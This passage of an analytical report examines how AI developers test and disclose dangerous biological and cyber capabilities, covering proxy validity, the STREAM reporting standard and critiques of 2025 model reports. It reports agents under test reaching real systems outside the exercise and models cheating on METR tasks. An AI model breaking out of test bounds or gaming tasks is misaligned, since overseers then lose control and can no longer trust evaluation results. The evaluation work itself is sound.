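The second figure follows from the first, but readers can't reproduce the first because Vaccaro and colleagues print all the ratings without listing the biosecurity weights they refer to. If every weight is 1, the ratings give 5.42 ÷ (9 × 10), or 0.06. If every weight is 1/18, so that the weights add up to 1, the answer is 1.08. Both choices treat the dimensions as equally important, but the answers differ because each weight appears once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling all the weights halves the score. A weight of about 0.077 on every dimension gives 0.78, and so would countless other combinations.

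Cosine similarity, a standard measure without this defect, gives 0.90 for the same ratings with equal weights. Nearly all of the difference between the tasks comes from the four risk dimensions, which include how easily someone could detect the activity and how far the harm could spread. The tasks are almost identical on the other 14 dimensions, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Evaluators deliberately make a harmless proxy differ from the target task in risk, so the overall score depends largely on how much weight the risk dimensions receive.

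The predicted validity of 0.88 also depends on two coefficients, b₀ = 0.75 and b₁ = 1.59, that Vaccaro and colleagues assumed for illustration rather than estimated from data. With those values, a proxy that has nothing in common with the target task still has a 68% chance of being valid, so most of the 0.88 doesn't depend on how similar the tasks are. A proxy with a perfect score of 1 has a 91% chance.

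"Valid" is also a modest claim here, because it means a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. A correlation of 0.25 would account for about 6% of the variation. Elsewhere, the same paper suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25%, which requires a correlation above 0.5.

Vaccaro and colleagues say that the details of their scheme still need testing, and a scheme like it could make experts' disagreements easier to see. But estimating the coefficients would require measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target. For weapons, another harmless task would have to stand in for the target, and evaluators would have to assume that the measured relationship also held for the hazardous task.

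### A ladder of harmless tasks

Evaluators can at least shorten that last step by testing in stages. They could start with written questions, then test plans, single laboratory procedures, a linked sequence of procedures, and finally a complete project with a harmless organism. They would check whether scores at each stage predicted performance at the next. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

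The existing studies used different people and different tasks, so they are only weak evidence of the stage at which AI stopped helping. Evaluators could be much more confident if the same participants used the same models at every stage.

Checking that each stage predicts the next does not show that the first stage predicts the last. If written scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the quality of plans, and the quality of plans has a correlation of 0.7 with laboratory success, the correlation between written scores and laboratory success could still be about zero. This is because the quality of plans might depend partly on a skill that the written test measures and partly on a different skill that matters in the laboratory. Evaluators who want to rely on the written test need to compare it directly with the most realistic task they can run.

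ABC-Bench, the set of agent tasks described earlier, includes a small comparison between a simulated task and the real one. Liu and colleagues report that the model whose programs worked in all three robot trials did less well in the simulation. They suspect that it did not always check its work there, whereas in the laboratory it had to correct every error before the program would run. In this case, the simulation understated what the model could do with ordinary help. But three trials are few, and a model with a true success rate of only 37% would succeed in all three about one time in twenty.

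The robot experiment and the novice trial support opposite conclusions. This is likely because the robot supplied the manual precision and the manufacturer supplied the instructions, so the model had to contribute only what it was good at. How well a proxy predicts the real task depends on what the person or machine using the model can already do. If a threat model involves a well-equipped group, results from novices may be the wrong comparison.

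Liu and colleagues list seven principles for designing proxy tests. The tests should measure abilities that could be misused while limiting information hazards, let models act as agents with tools, and cover both a range of abilities and successive steps on a path to harm. They should also run quickly, with objective, repeatable scoring and precisely specified human baselines. These requirements are sensible, but a test could meet all seven without anyone having shown that it predicts performance on the real task.

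### What human baselines can validate

Human baselines offer some evidence that a test is valid if they include people of different skill levels. Without AI, experts scored about four times as high as novices on the virology test, so it detects something that virologists have and novices lack. Virologists usually acquire written knowledge and practical skill together, over years of laboratory work, so a high score from a virologist is a reasonable sign of both. A model can acquire the written knowledge alone, which makes its high score weaker evidence of practical skill.

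ABC-Bench shows how much a human baseline depends on the test conditions. Biologists spent 175 hours in total on its three tasks. They averaged 0.33 out of 1 on designing DNA fragments and 0.22 on a task about screening DNA orders, neither much better than their average on the robot task. Every model tested beat the median expert on every task for which it gave usable answers. But the experts had to write code, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA with specialised software or by hand. They required the experts to have two years of programming experience and still found coding errors in several submissions. The low human scores therefore partly measure programming skill, and may exaggerate the models' advantage in biology.

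The model scores also need careful interpretation. Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published method to follow. The best average on that task was 0.78, and several models refused it entirely. Liu and colleagues exclude refusals from the averages, which is reasonable for measuring ability, but it means that one model's perfect score for designing DNA fragments leaves out more than half of its attempts.

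The control group's resources can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on one long virology task, where novices scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. They had given both groups the scientific paper containing the essential method, and suspect this removed most of what AI could have added. Some model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the results. Still, a developer could make uplift look small by giving the control group unusually good resources, or large by giving it poor ones.

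### Predicting later results

A proxy that predicts the results of future trials would deserve more trust than one that merely resembles the target task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a formula that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, so that developers could estimate a new model's uplift within days and save human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. But fitting a formula with several benchmarks requires many comparable trials, and there has been only one large laboratory trial.

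Righetti proposes that an independent team should run such trials about every six months and use them to check the faster tests. Each trial could include several models, since most of the cost is fixed. He accepts that a developer might release a model before the next trial, provided the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. That would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

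To test a proxy properly, evaluators would have to record their predictions beforehand. Parry and colleagues have already collected some predictions. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. In a group of 77 people, 7% is about five, compared with the four who succeeded in 2025. A repeat of the same size could detect a large increase, but it could not distinguish the forecasters' expectation from no change. To do that, it would need more participants, or tasks that more of them could finish.

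### Cyber tests and defended networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can build tests that are much closer to the real task. A simulated network can run the same software as a real one, with the same flaws, so commands that break into the copy will often work on the original. Hacking has no equivalent of a novice's difficulty with handling cells. An organisation can also invite evaluators to attack its systems, which lets them check some predictions against a real network.

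Simulations often lack defenders who investigate alarms, cut off compromised machines and repair flaws. A model that makes hundreds of noisy attempts might eventually succeed in an undefended simulation, but its first few attempts might expose it in a real company. Evaluators could measure the difference by running the model on the same simulated network with and without active defenders, and reporting how often the defenders caught it. Success without defenders is good evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws, but weaker evidence that it could complete an attack on an organisation that is watching for one.

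Uplift studies with people are also scarce in cybersecurity. Vaccaro and colleagues list only one, in which 62 volunteers at Meta attempted a challenge with and without AI. Meta reported no significant effect and published no data.

Simulations can also understate what an agent can do, even when they look easier than a real attack. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real systems outside the exercise, an ability that a score for the assigned task would not have captured. Evaluators can't calculate a success rate from the disclosed break-ins alone, because the rate also depends on how many attempts failed. To estimate it, they would need complete logs of what their agents tried, including actions unrelated to the task.

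## What a full disclosure of a proxy contains

Outsiders can judge a proxy test only if the developer publishes enough about it. The STREAM reporting standard is an attempt to list what developers need to publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. Before publishing version 1 in August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues looked at earlier proposals on human baselines, elicitation and other parts of an evaluation, but found none that covered the whole process in a form developers could easily use in a model report.

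### How STREAM grades a report

The standard grew out of a checklist that Righetti, one of its authors, had written for analysing test reports on CBRN weapons. The three lead authors extended it separately, then compared and merged their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. They don't say how closely the five graders agreed, although one of their own criteria requires evaluators to report this.

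McCaslin and colleagues also wanted companies to be able to use the standard, so they dropped or changed criteria that experts had flagged as potentially sensitive and tried not to demand much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. The list therefore describes what a company could reasonably publish now, which may be less than an outsider would want.

Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups: three on threat relevance, nine on how evaluators built and graded the test, three on elicitation, three on the model's results, five on baselines and five on interpretation. No single test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only when people grade the answers, others apply only when a model does, and tests with and without a human baseline have separate criteria. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20, and a short-answer test with a human baseline and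 human graders has to meet 23.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further details that count toward full credit. For the size of the test, the minimum is the number of questions the model answered. If those questions came from a longer test, the further details are the original's length and how the evaluators chose the subset. A report earns 1 point if it contains the minimum and all or most of the further details, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. A report that explains how the evaluators chose a subset but never gives the number of questions therefore scores 0.

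Graders mark each test separately, except on the five interpretation criteria, which they can apply once to the whole report. They count only what the model report contains. If a benchmark's designers published a human baseline in their own paper, the developer has to restate it in the report, because a reader who goes looking for it could easily find a baseline for a different version of the test.

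McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny, however high its total score, unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They award half points only to recognise partial efforts. This strictness matters because every criterion is worth the same, so a report on one multiple-choice test could leave out everything about threat relevance and still score 17 out of 20, or 85%.

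### The proxy, its thresholds and an example question

The three threat-relevance criteria concern the proxy itself. To meet the first, a report must at least identify the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the AI capability that the company is worried about, and let readers infer which of these threats each test relates to. For full credit, it must state that link clearly and briefly explain why the test is a suitable measure. The report should also mention any major limitations of a test, such as a large expected difference between the tested skill and the real-world one.

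McCaslin and colleagues give a model answer for every criterion. In these answers, the attackers are a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and the main obstacle for many such groups is laboratory technique. The evaluators use troubleshooting questions because their expert advisers often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. The word "often" matters because, if some advisers know of a route that requires little troubleshooting, a low score rules out less than the company claims.

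The second criterion covers what the score means. A report must at least disclose whether the test could provide strong evidence that a capability is present or absent. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as such evidence, the reason for choosing them, and whether the evaluators chose them before or after running the test.

In STREAM's example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has the ability, and means further testing is needed. The evaluators chose 60% because novices with a science education averaged that score, and they argue that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. They registered the threshold with an outside party beforehand. They also admit about 30% of the questions concern a narrow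 set of techniques that most attackers would probably not use.

That admission could change how a reader interprets the result. Suppose a model gets 70% of the relevant questions right and 30% of the others. Its overall score is 58%, so the evaluators would rule the capability out, even though its score on the relevant questions beat the novices' overall average. Nobody outside the company could spot this possibility without knowing that 30% of the questions aren't relevant.

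A developer can satisfy this criterion with answers that reflect badly on the test. If it set the threshold after seeing the score, it can still earn full credit by admitting this. If it discloses that a test contributed little to the safety assessment, it doesn't have to give a threshold. These rules encourage honesty, but readers still have to check that the developer's conclusion doesn't depend on a test it described as unimportant.

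The third criterion requires the report to include at least one test question with a sample answer. The developer may redact sensitive parts if readers can still see how complex the task is. STREAM's example redacts the subject of the question and roughly 1,000 words of the answer, but it leaves the structure visible and places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

An example is useful because a label like "laboratory troubleshooting" could describe a question that anyone can answer from a manual or one that takes years of practice. But the developer picks the example and would benefit from an unusually easy one, which would make a low score look reassuring and a high score look unremarkable. Full credit therefore requires the developer to say whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and in relevance to the threat.

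### What the other criteria let readers check

The nine criteria on construction and grading help readers judge whether a score reliably measures anything. Readers need to know the number of questions, for example, because a model that would get 60% right in the long run could easily score from 46% to 74% on a test with 48 independent questions. A result just under a 60% threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model's long-run score is below 60%. Readers also need to know who wrote the answer key and whether anyone checked it. A rigid key can mark good answers wrong, which is dangerous if the developer treats a low score as reassuring.

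For open-ended questions, the report should describe the graders, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, because researchers have found that models tend to favour answers from models in their own family. The evaluators must also disclose whether they compared its grades with those of human experts. STREAM's example includes this comparison for 10% of the answers and reports a correlation of about 0.8.

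The elicitation criteria cover whether the evaluators tested the model that customers will get and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. They also cover safeguards, because a model that refuses half the questions may be able to answer them. Testing a version without safeguards can still underestimate the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two tests of an OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages performance. They recommend testing both versions.

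The three criteria on results require average or maximum scores, a measure of uncertainty, and results under different conditions. The hypothetical model in STREAM averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra software to organise its work. Its score reaches 63.7% when it also has more time and the evaluators keep the best of five answers. If the 60% threshold from the earlier example applied to this test, the company could clear the model by reporting only the first result.

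If a report's highest figure comes from keeping the best of five answers, the report has to say so. That figure shows what the model can produce, but it may overstate the help a novice would get, because a novice might not be able to tell which of the five answers is best.

A full disclosure also describes the human baseline, including who the participants were, how the evaluators recruited them, how much time and help they had, and what motivated them. Poorly motivated participants score low, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison. Too high a baseline is worse for safety when the average novice score sets the rule-out threshold. If the "novices" have some relevant experience, the threshold rises and the evaluators may clear a model they should have tested further.

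A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and provide another point of comparison, such as a panel of experts or an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons between models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last one the company accepted while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

The interpretation criteria cover the final decision. The developer should describe how much each test contributed to its conclusion, what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance. It should also forecast how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. Finally, it should disclose how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed, because a conclusion deserves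 more confidence when staff had time to consider the results and agreed.

### A worked disclosure

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could coach untrained people through practical biology by text. The company writes questions about kitchen fermentation, such as failed loaves, yoghurt and cider, which are harmless enough to publish. People grade the short answers and the test has a human baseline, so 23 STREAM criteria apply. The company, the test and every figure in the table are fictional.

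| Question | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| What does the test measure, and for which threat? | Whether the model can diagnose failures in practical work with living cultures. The threat is that untrained people with little money misuse known biological agents. The company believes that most of them would fail at the practical work. |
| Why is it a suitable measure? | Two microbiologists advised that anyone guiding such work must be able to diagnose failures from a written description. Kitchen faults are simpler and better documented than laboratory faults. |
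| What do the scores mean? | A score below 40%, the novices' average, is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A score of 40% or more calls for further tests. No score proves that the ability is present. |
| When did the company decide this? | After the novice study but before testing the model. |
| What is a typical question? | "A loaf rose well in the tin but collapsed in the oven. Why, and what should the baker change?" Answer: the dough rose for too long, so shorten the final rise. Difficulty and relevance are about average for the test. |
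| How many questions are there, and how do they score? | 200 short-answer questions. The model answered all of them. Half a mark for the cause, half for the remedy. |
| Who wrote and checked the answers? | Four baking and dairy instructors from a college wrote them. Two others checked them and removed ambiguous questions before testing. |
| Who graded the model? | Three cookery teachers, whom the company recruited through the same college. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each answer. |
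| How did they grade, and did they agree? | Two teachers marked each answer against a key, and the third settled disagreements. Agreement was high: 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. |
| Which version did the company test? | The released version, with training to refuse harmful requests and a filter on its outputs. It refused no questions, so the company did not try to get round these safeguards. |
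| How hard did the evaluators try? | They spent 40 hours improving the prompt on 20 separate questions. The model had web search and up to two minutes per answer. An appendix contains the prompt and all settings. |
| How well did the model do? | It averaged 52% over five full runs, with a 95% interval of 46% to 58%. The best run was 55%. |
| Did the conditions matter? | Without web search, it averaged 45%. |
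| Who provided the human baseline? | 30 adults who had never fermented food and answered an advertisement in one city. They averaged 40%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 45%. |
| Under what conditions? | Each had three hours for 50 randomly chosen questions, with web search but no AI, and earned a bonus for correct answers. They spent about three minutes on each question. |
| What did the company conclude? | It cannot rule the ability out. This test was the main evidence. The company will keep stricter safeguards until it has run a study with novices in a kitchen. |
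| What would have changed the conclusion? | A score below 40%. The company registered this rule with an outside evaluator before the test. |
| What does it expect next? | Better prompts could add five points within six months, judging by gains on earlier models. The next model may perform well enough to need stricter safeguards permanently. |
| How long did staff have, and did they disagree? | Nine working days. One of six reviewers thought 40% was too high a bar for ruling the ability out, because the novices had web search. The head of safety considered the objection and kept the threshold. |

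With this information, an outsider can check the company's reasoning without having to accept its rules. The whole interval for the model's score is above 40%, so the company's failure to rule out the ability is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model had scored 37%, with an interval of 31% to 43%, the company's rule would have cleared it even though its long-run average might be above 40%. A more cautious reader could require the top of the interval to be below 40% and would need no further information from the company to apply that rule.

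The sixth reviewer's objection is also useful because readers can now see that there was a choice of threshold. If novices without web search had averaged only 30%, a threshold based on them would have ruled out fewer models. Neither threshold is obviously right, since a real attacker would have web search.

### Direct measures, related measures and predictors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published draft advice on choosing and documenting benchmarks. It released the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft,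 argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. For a dangerous capability, that would help distinguish a model that gives good advice half the time on each step from one that always gives good advice on half the steps.

NIST does not appear to have finalised its text. *Best Practice*, guidance from July 2026 that builds on it, still linked to the January draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote this guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests.

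The International Network advises evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome. In this report's earlier examples, a test in which a model writes attack code and a grader runs it is a fairly direct measure of that skill, while troubleshooting questions are conceptually related to coaching a novice in a laboratory. A benchmark score is a predictor if evaluators use it to forecast the result of an uplift study.

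The evidence for a proxy should suit its relationship to the capability. For a direct measure, the International Network recommends checking whether the questions cover the full range of relevant tasks and whether their format resembles real use. For a related measure, evaluators should draw on threat models, use cases and subject-matter expertise to argue for the connection. The guidance gives no separate instructions for predictors, but the natural evidence is a record of past predictions and their outcomes. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI evaluations, calls this predictive validity and distinguishes it from agreement with other tests of the same ability. It treats both as parts of a larger case for validity, so one does not replace the other.

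Most biological question sets are related measures at best, so their validity usually depends on expert opinion. Expert opinion alone is weak evidence, as the virologists' poor forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial showed. Requiring developers to state how a test relates to the capability would at least stop them from treating a related measure as a direct one.

The International Network also recommends some disclosures that go beyond STREAM's criteria. Evaluators should report whether a model mentioned that it was being tested, since it might behave differently in real use. They should also refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. The network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final result as a starting point, but accepts that the right split depends on the size of the test. On a 200-question test, that share would be only 40 to 60 questions,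 which would make the margin of error very wide. The company in the worked example avoided this by refining its prompt on 20 extra questions.

Another warning is that evaluators who want automatic grading may drift towards abilities that are easy for a machine to score, rather than the ones they set out to measure. The International Network therefore advises them to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, and to compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers. However, unlike STREAM's second criterion, its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it without setting a rule-out threshold.

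### Uplift studies and other domains

STREAM still appears to be in its first version. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied version 1 to published reports in October 2025, and the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which hosts the standard, listed no successor in January 2026. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward.

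Most of the criteria could plausibly apply to any test, since a reader always needs to know the model version, the tools and the uncertainty. But an agent that attacks a simulated network produces much more than a list of answers, so a cyber version would also have to cover what the network contained, whether anyone was defending it, and what the agent did beyond its assigned task. Version 1 partly covers this by requiring a description of the agent's tools and working environment.

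For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues provide preliminary guidance without scores. They interviewed people who had run such studies. Several found it hard to design a task that was a good proxy, and equally hard to know how good a proxy it was. Many were highly sceptical of tasks in which participants only write a plan. The resulting advice is to disclose how the researchers designed the task, whether they consulted experts, and the participants' background and training in using AI. Readers also need to know what the control group could use, because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. If control participants used AI without permission, the study would understate the model's effect.

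### Good reporting of a bad test

The fermentation test could earn all 23 points. Its disclosure is clear and candid, and the company drew a cautious conclusion from the result. But the only reason to think the test is related to laboratory work is the opinion of two microbiologists. A model might diagnose a collapsed loaf because thousands of web pages discuss them, and still be no use in a laboratory. Or it might fail the baking questions but give good laboratory advice, in which case a low score would be falsely reassuring.

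McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a worthless proxy can therefore score full marks. They designed STREAM to grade reporting quality, and write that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", provided it contains the information outsiders need to discover the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

A disclosure standard can reasonably require a description of the tests and leave others to judge their quality. Medical journals similarly ask researchers to report trials in a standard form and leave reviewers to decide whether a trial was any good. A standard that also graded the tests would have to settle disputes about threat models that experts have not resolved. NIST also treats test validity as an open problem. It observes that claims about AI capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measured, and asks how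 evaluators can develop construct validity.

However, the reply depends on outsiders being able to find the flaw from the report, and version 1 does not always require enough information for that. The strongest evidence about a proxy is a comparison with performance on a more realistic task, but no criterion requires the developer to mention such a comparison or to say that none has been made. One sentence of justification is enough for full credit on threat relevance. Developers must describe major limitations only if there are any, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often cannot tell when a developer has ignored a conditional requirement like this.

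The standard already requires this sort of evidence for a less important question, whether automated grading is reliable. If a model grades the answers, the evaluators must disclose whether they checked its grades against those of human experts or another automated grader. Full credit requires either a figure for the agreement or, if they made no such check, a statement that says so and explains why. The same rule could apply to the whole test.

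A further criterion on evidence of validation might look like this:

- **Minimum:** whether anyone has compared scores on the proxy with performance on a more realistic task. "Nobody has" would be an acceptable answer.
- **Full credit:** what the more realistic task was, how many models and people took part, how closely the results matched and with what uncertainty, whether anyone recorded predictions beforehand, and how the task differed from the threat model. If nobody has made a comparison, the developer would explain why.

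This would fit the authors' aim of avoiding extra work, since it asks only for what the developer knows. It could also change a reader's view of the fermentation test completely. Suppose the company added the following (fictional) result to its table:

"Four groups of 60 novices tried to make bread and yoghurt. In the group without AI, 10 people succeeded. The other three groups each used a different model. These models had scored 31%, 44% and 58% on the test, and 24, 26 and 28 people succeeded with them, respectively. Nobody has compared scores on the test with performance in a laboratory."

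The weakest model scored well below 40%, so the company's rule would have cleared it. But more than twice as many people succeeded in the kitchen with that model as without AI. Almost as many succeeded with it as with the best model, which scored much higher on the test. The rule-out threshold would therefore be indefensible even if every other line of the disclosure were accurate.

Agreement between two question sets would be much weaker evidence, because a model with good general knowledge of biology may do well on both even if neither measures the ability to guide practical work. If developers could earn full credit by reporting such agreement, many probably would, since it is far cheaper than a trial. The criterion should therefore specify a more realistic task rather than another test.

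Some relevant evidence already exists. For example, a developer that relied on virology troubleshooting scores would have to report the result and limitations of the 2025 laboratory trial.

No comparison can include an actual weapon, so the developer should say that the last step, to a weapon, is an assumption and give its reasons.

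## What published reports disclose and what their omissions change

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies released these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so the grades show what developers disclosed without that standard to follow, and practice has changed since then.

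### How three reports from 2025 scored

Reed and colleagues chose three companies that had promised to test their models for chemical and biological risks, and took one report from each. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little to grade, so these three were among the most open in the industry.

For most tests, two of the three authors graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one author did the first round of grading for Gemini because time was short. They sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them. The procedure was careful, but all three had helped write STREAM, so it doesn't show whether other people would grade the same way. They accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of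 the grades.

Up to 23 criteria can apply to a single test. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. These totals make the reports look more complete than they were, because they take the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports. For its best-documented tests, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

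Developers could fix some of these omissions by adopting one another's reporting practices. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions on which virologists average about 22%. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human baseline, but no report included both, so none showed readers both how the model compared with experts and how much of the difference could be due to chance.

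None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Developers may have left out examples and elicitation details for security or commercial reasons, as Reed and colleagues suggest. Those reasons are less convincing as an explanation for leaving out the conditions. Anthropic had already published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither said which combination of results would have raised its estimate of the risk.

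Reed and colleagues think a developer can be justified in weighing all the evidence together rather than following a fixed rule. They therefore ask only that the developer publicly register, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. The developer could still reach a different judgment, but readers would notice and could ask why.

### What the missing details would have changed

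Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors on each of six tests, but not whether it was as good as a human expert. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. If Google DeepMind had required a score below expert level to rule the capability out, none of the six tests would clearly have done so.

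As Reed and colleagues point out, comparing Gemini with the added expert baseline on the virology test exaggerates the model's lead, because the experts had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to choose only one. A reader who looked up the expert score without checking the test format could easily miss this.

The same difference in format affected OpenAI's results. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the version of the virology test that asks for one answer, which suggests that the newer model was no better at troubleshooting. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, later tested both models on the version that requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

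OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been too saturated to distinguish the two models. This is plausible, although 59% is well below a perfect score. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement. It gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had made harder.

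Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". The report disclosed that the questions covered biological weapons and steps towards making them, but not what the model had to do. Recalling a fact is much easier than planning a project, and a high-level summary is much less useful to an attacker than a precise technical answer. Without knowing which of these the questions required, readers can't tell whether a high score would be fairly unremarkable or alarming.

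Readers could have learned a lot about this from one example with the sensitive parts removed. The test's small size would still have been a problem, since a score of 50% on 33 independent questions has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points in either direction.

### The charge that reports do not support their claims

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety, which is a more serious problem than missing details. Many of the models' scores seemed high enough to suggest danger. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety work.

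Stein-Perlman's clearest example is OpenAI's conclusion about o3. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological weapons, an ability that would have put them in its "High" risk category. It reported four biology tests. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, and on the other three it matched or beat the experts. He points out that OpenAI did not explain why these scores put the model just below the threshold rather than above it.

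Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the cyber results. OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and the company did not say what score would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on three simulated networks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of them, but did not give Opus 4's score. Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company did not disclose its thresholds either.

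In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described the biology benchmark LAB-Bench as saturated for its purposes and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Anthropic omitted this warning from its Claude 4 report, where it said that the new models were below the threshold on the same test. Somebody who read only the second report would therefore take the result as reassurance.

Stein-Perlman also argues that developers underestimate their models because of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had previously obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says that its scores are not directly comparable with METR's. That may be right, but readers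 need to know why before they can decide which score to believe.

Stein-Perlman says he chose his elicitation examples because they were bad. Too little information was public for a systematic comparison. The examples show that weak elicitation happens, but not how often.

A commenter on the post defended developers' high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't measure the ability to remember and learn over long projects, so a model can match experts on a test and still be much less useful than an expert. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices with access to o3 showed no significant gain, partly supports this argument. OpenAI may well have been right that o3 was not yet a serious help to novices.

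But the criticism is that the published evidence did not support OpenAI's conclusion, which could be true even if the conclusion was correct. OpenAI could have said that it expected novices to struggle with practical work however good the model's written answers were. Readers could then have checked that assumption against the trial's results when they came out. Without such an explanation, they could not tell whether OpenAI had reached its conclusion through good reasoning or luck.

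Developers concede part of the criticism about elicitation. In its o3 report, OpenAI described its test results as a lower bound on what the model might be able to do. This caution is fair, but a lower bound cannot show that a capability is absent unless readers know roughly how far the model's true ability could exceed it.

### Three time horizons for one model

Scoring choices can matter as much as elicitation. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

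The difference is even larger in METR's tests of autonomy. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. For a person working eight hours a day, the lowest figure is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks.

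Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes can overstate its ability, because finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from doing the work. Leaving them out makes the result depend on the remaining tasks, which may be unusually easy or hard.

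A developer that published only one of the figures, without the rule used to calculate it, would mislead its readers. If its danger threshold were 40 hours, it could report 11.3 hours and conclude that the model was safe, or report 71 hours and conclude that it was not. The lowest figure would look reassuring partly because the model had cheated, which is itself a concern in a system that works without supervision.

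Publishing all three figures solves this problem but does not make them precise. METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are well above that. Readers can reasonably conclude that METR's tasks could not establish how long GPT-5.6 Sol can work on its own.

### Meta's named private tests

Some developers now describe their private proxies in much more detail than Anthropic did for its 33 questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small, publicly downloadable model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta tested it against three other open models and concluded that it added no serious risk beyond what already existed.

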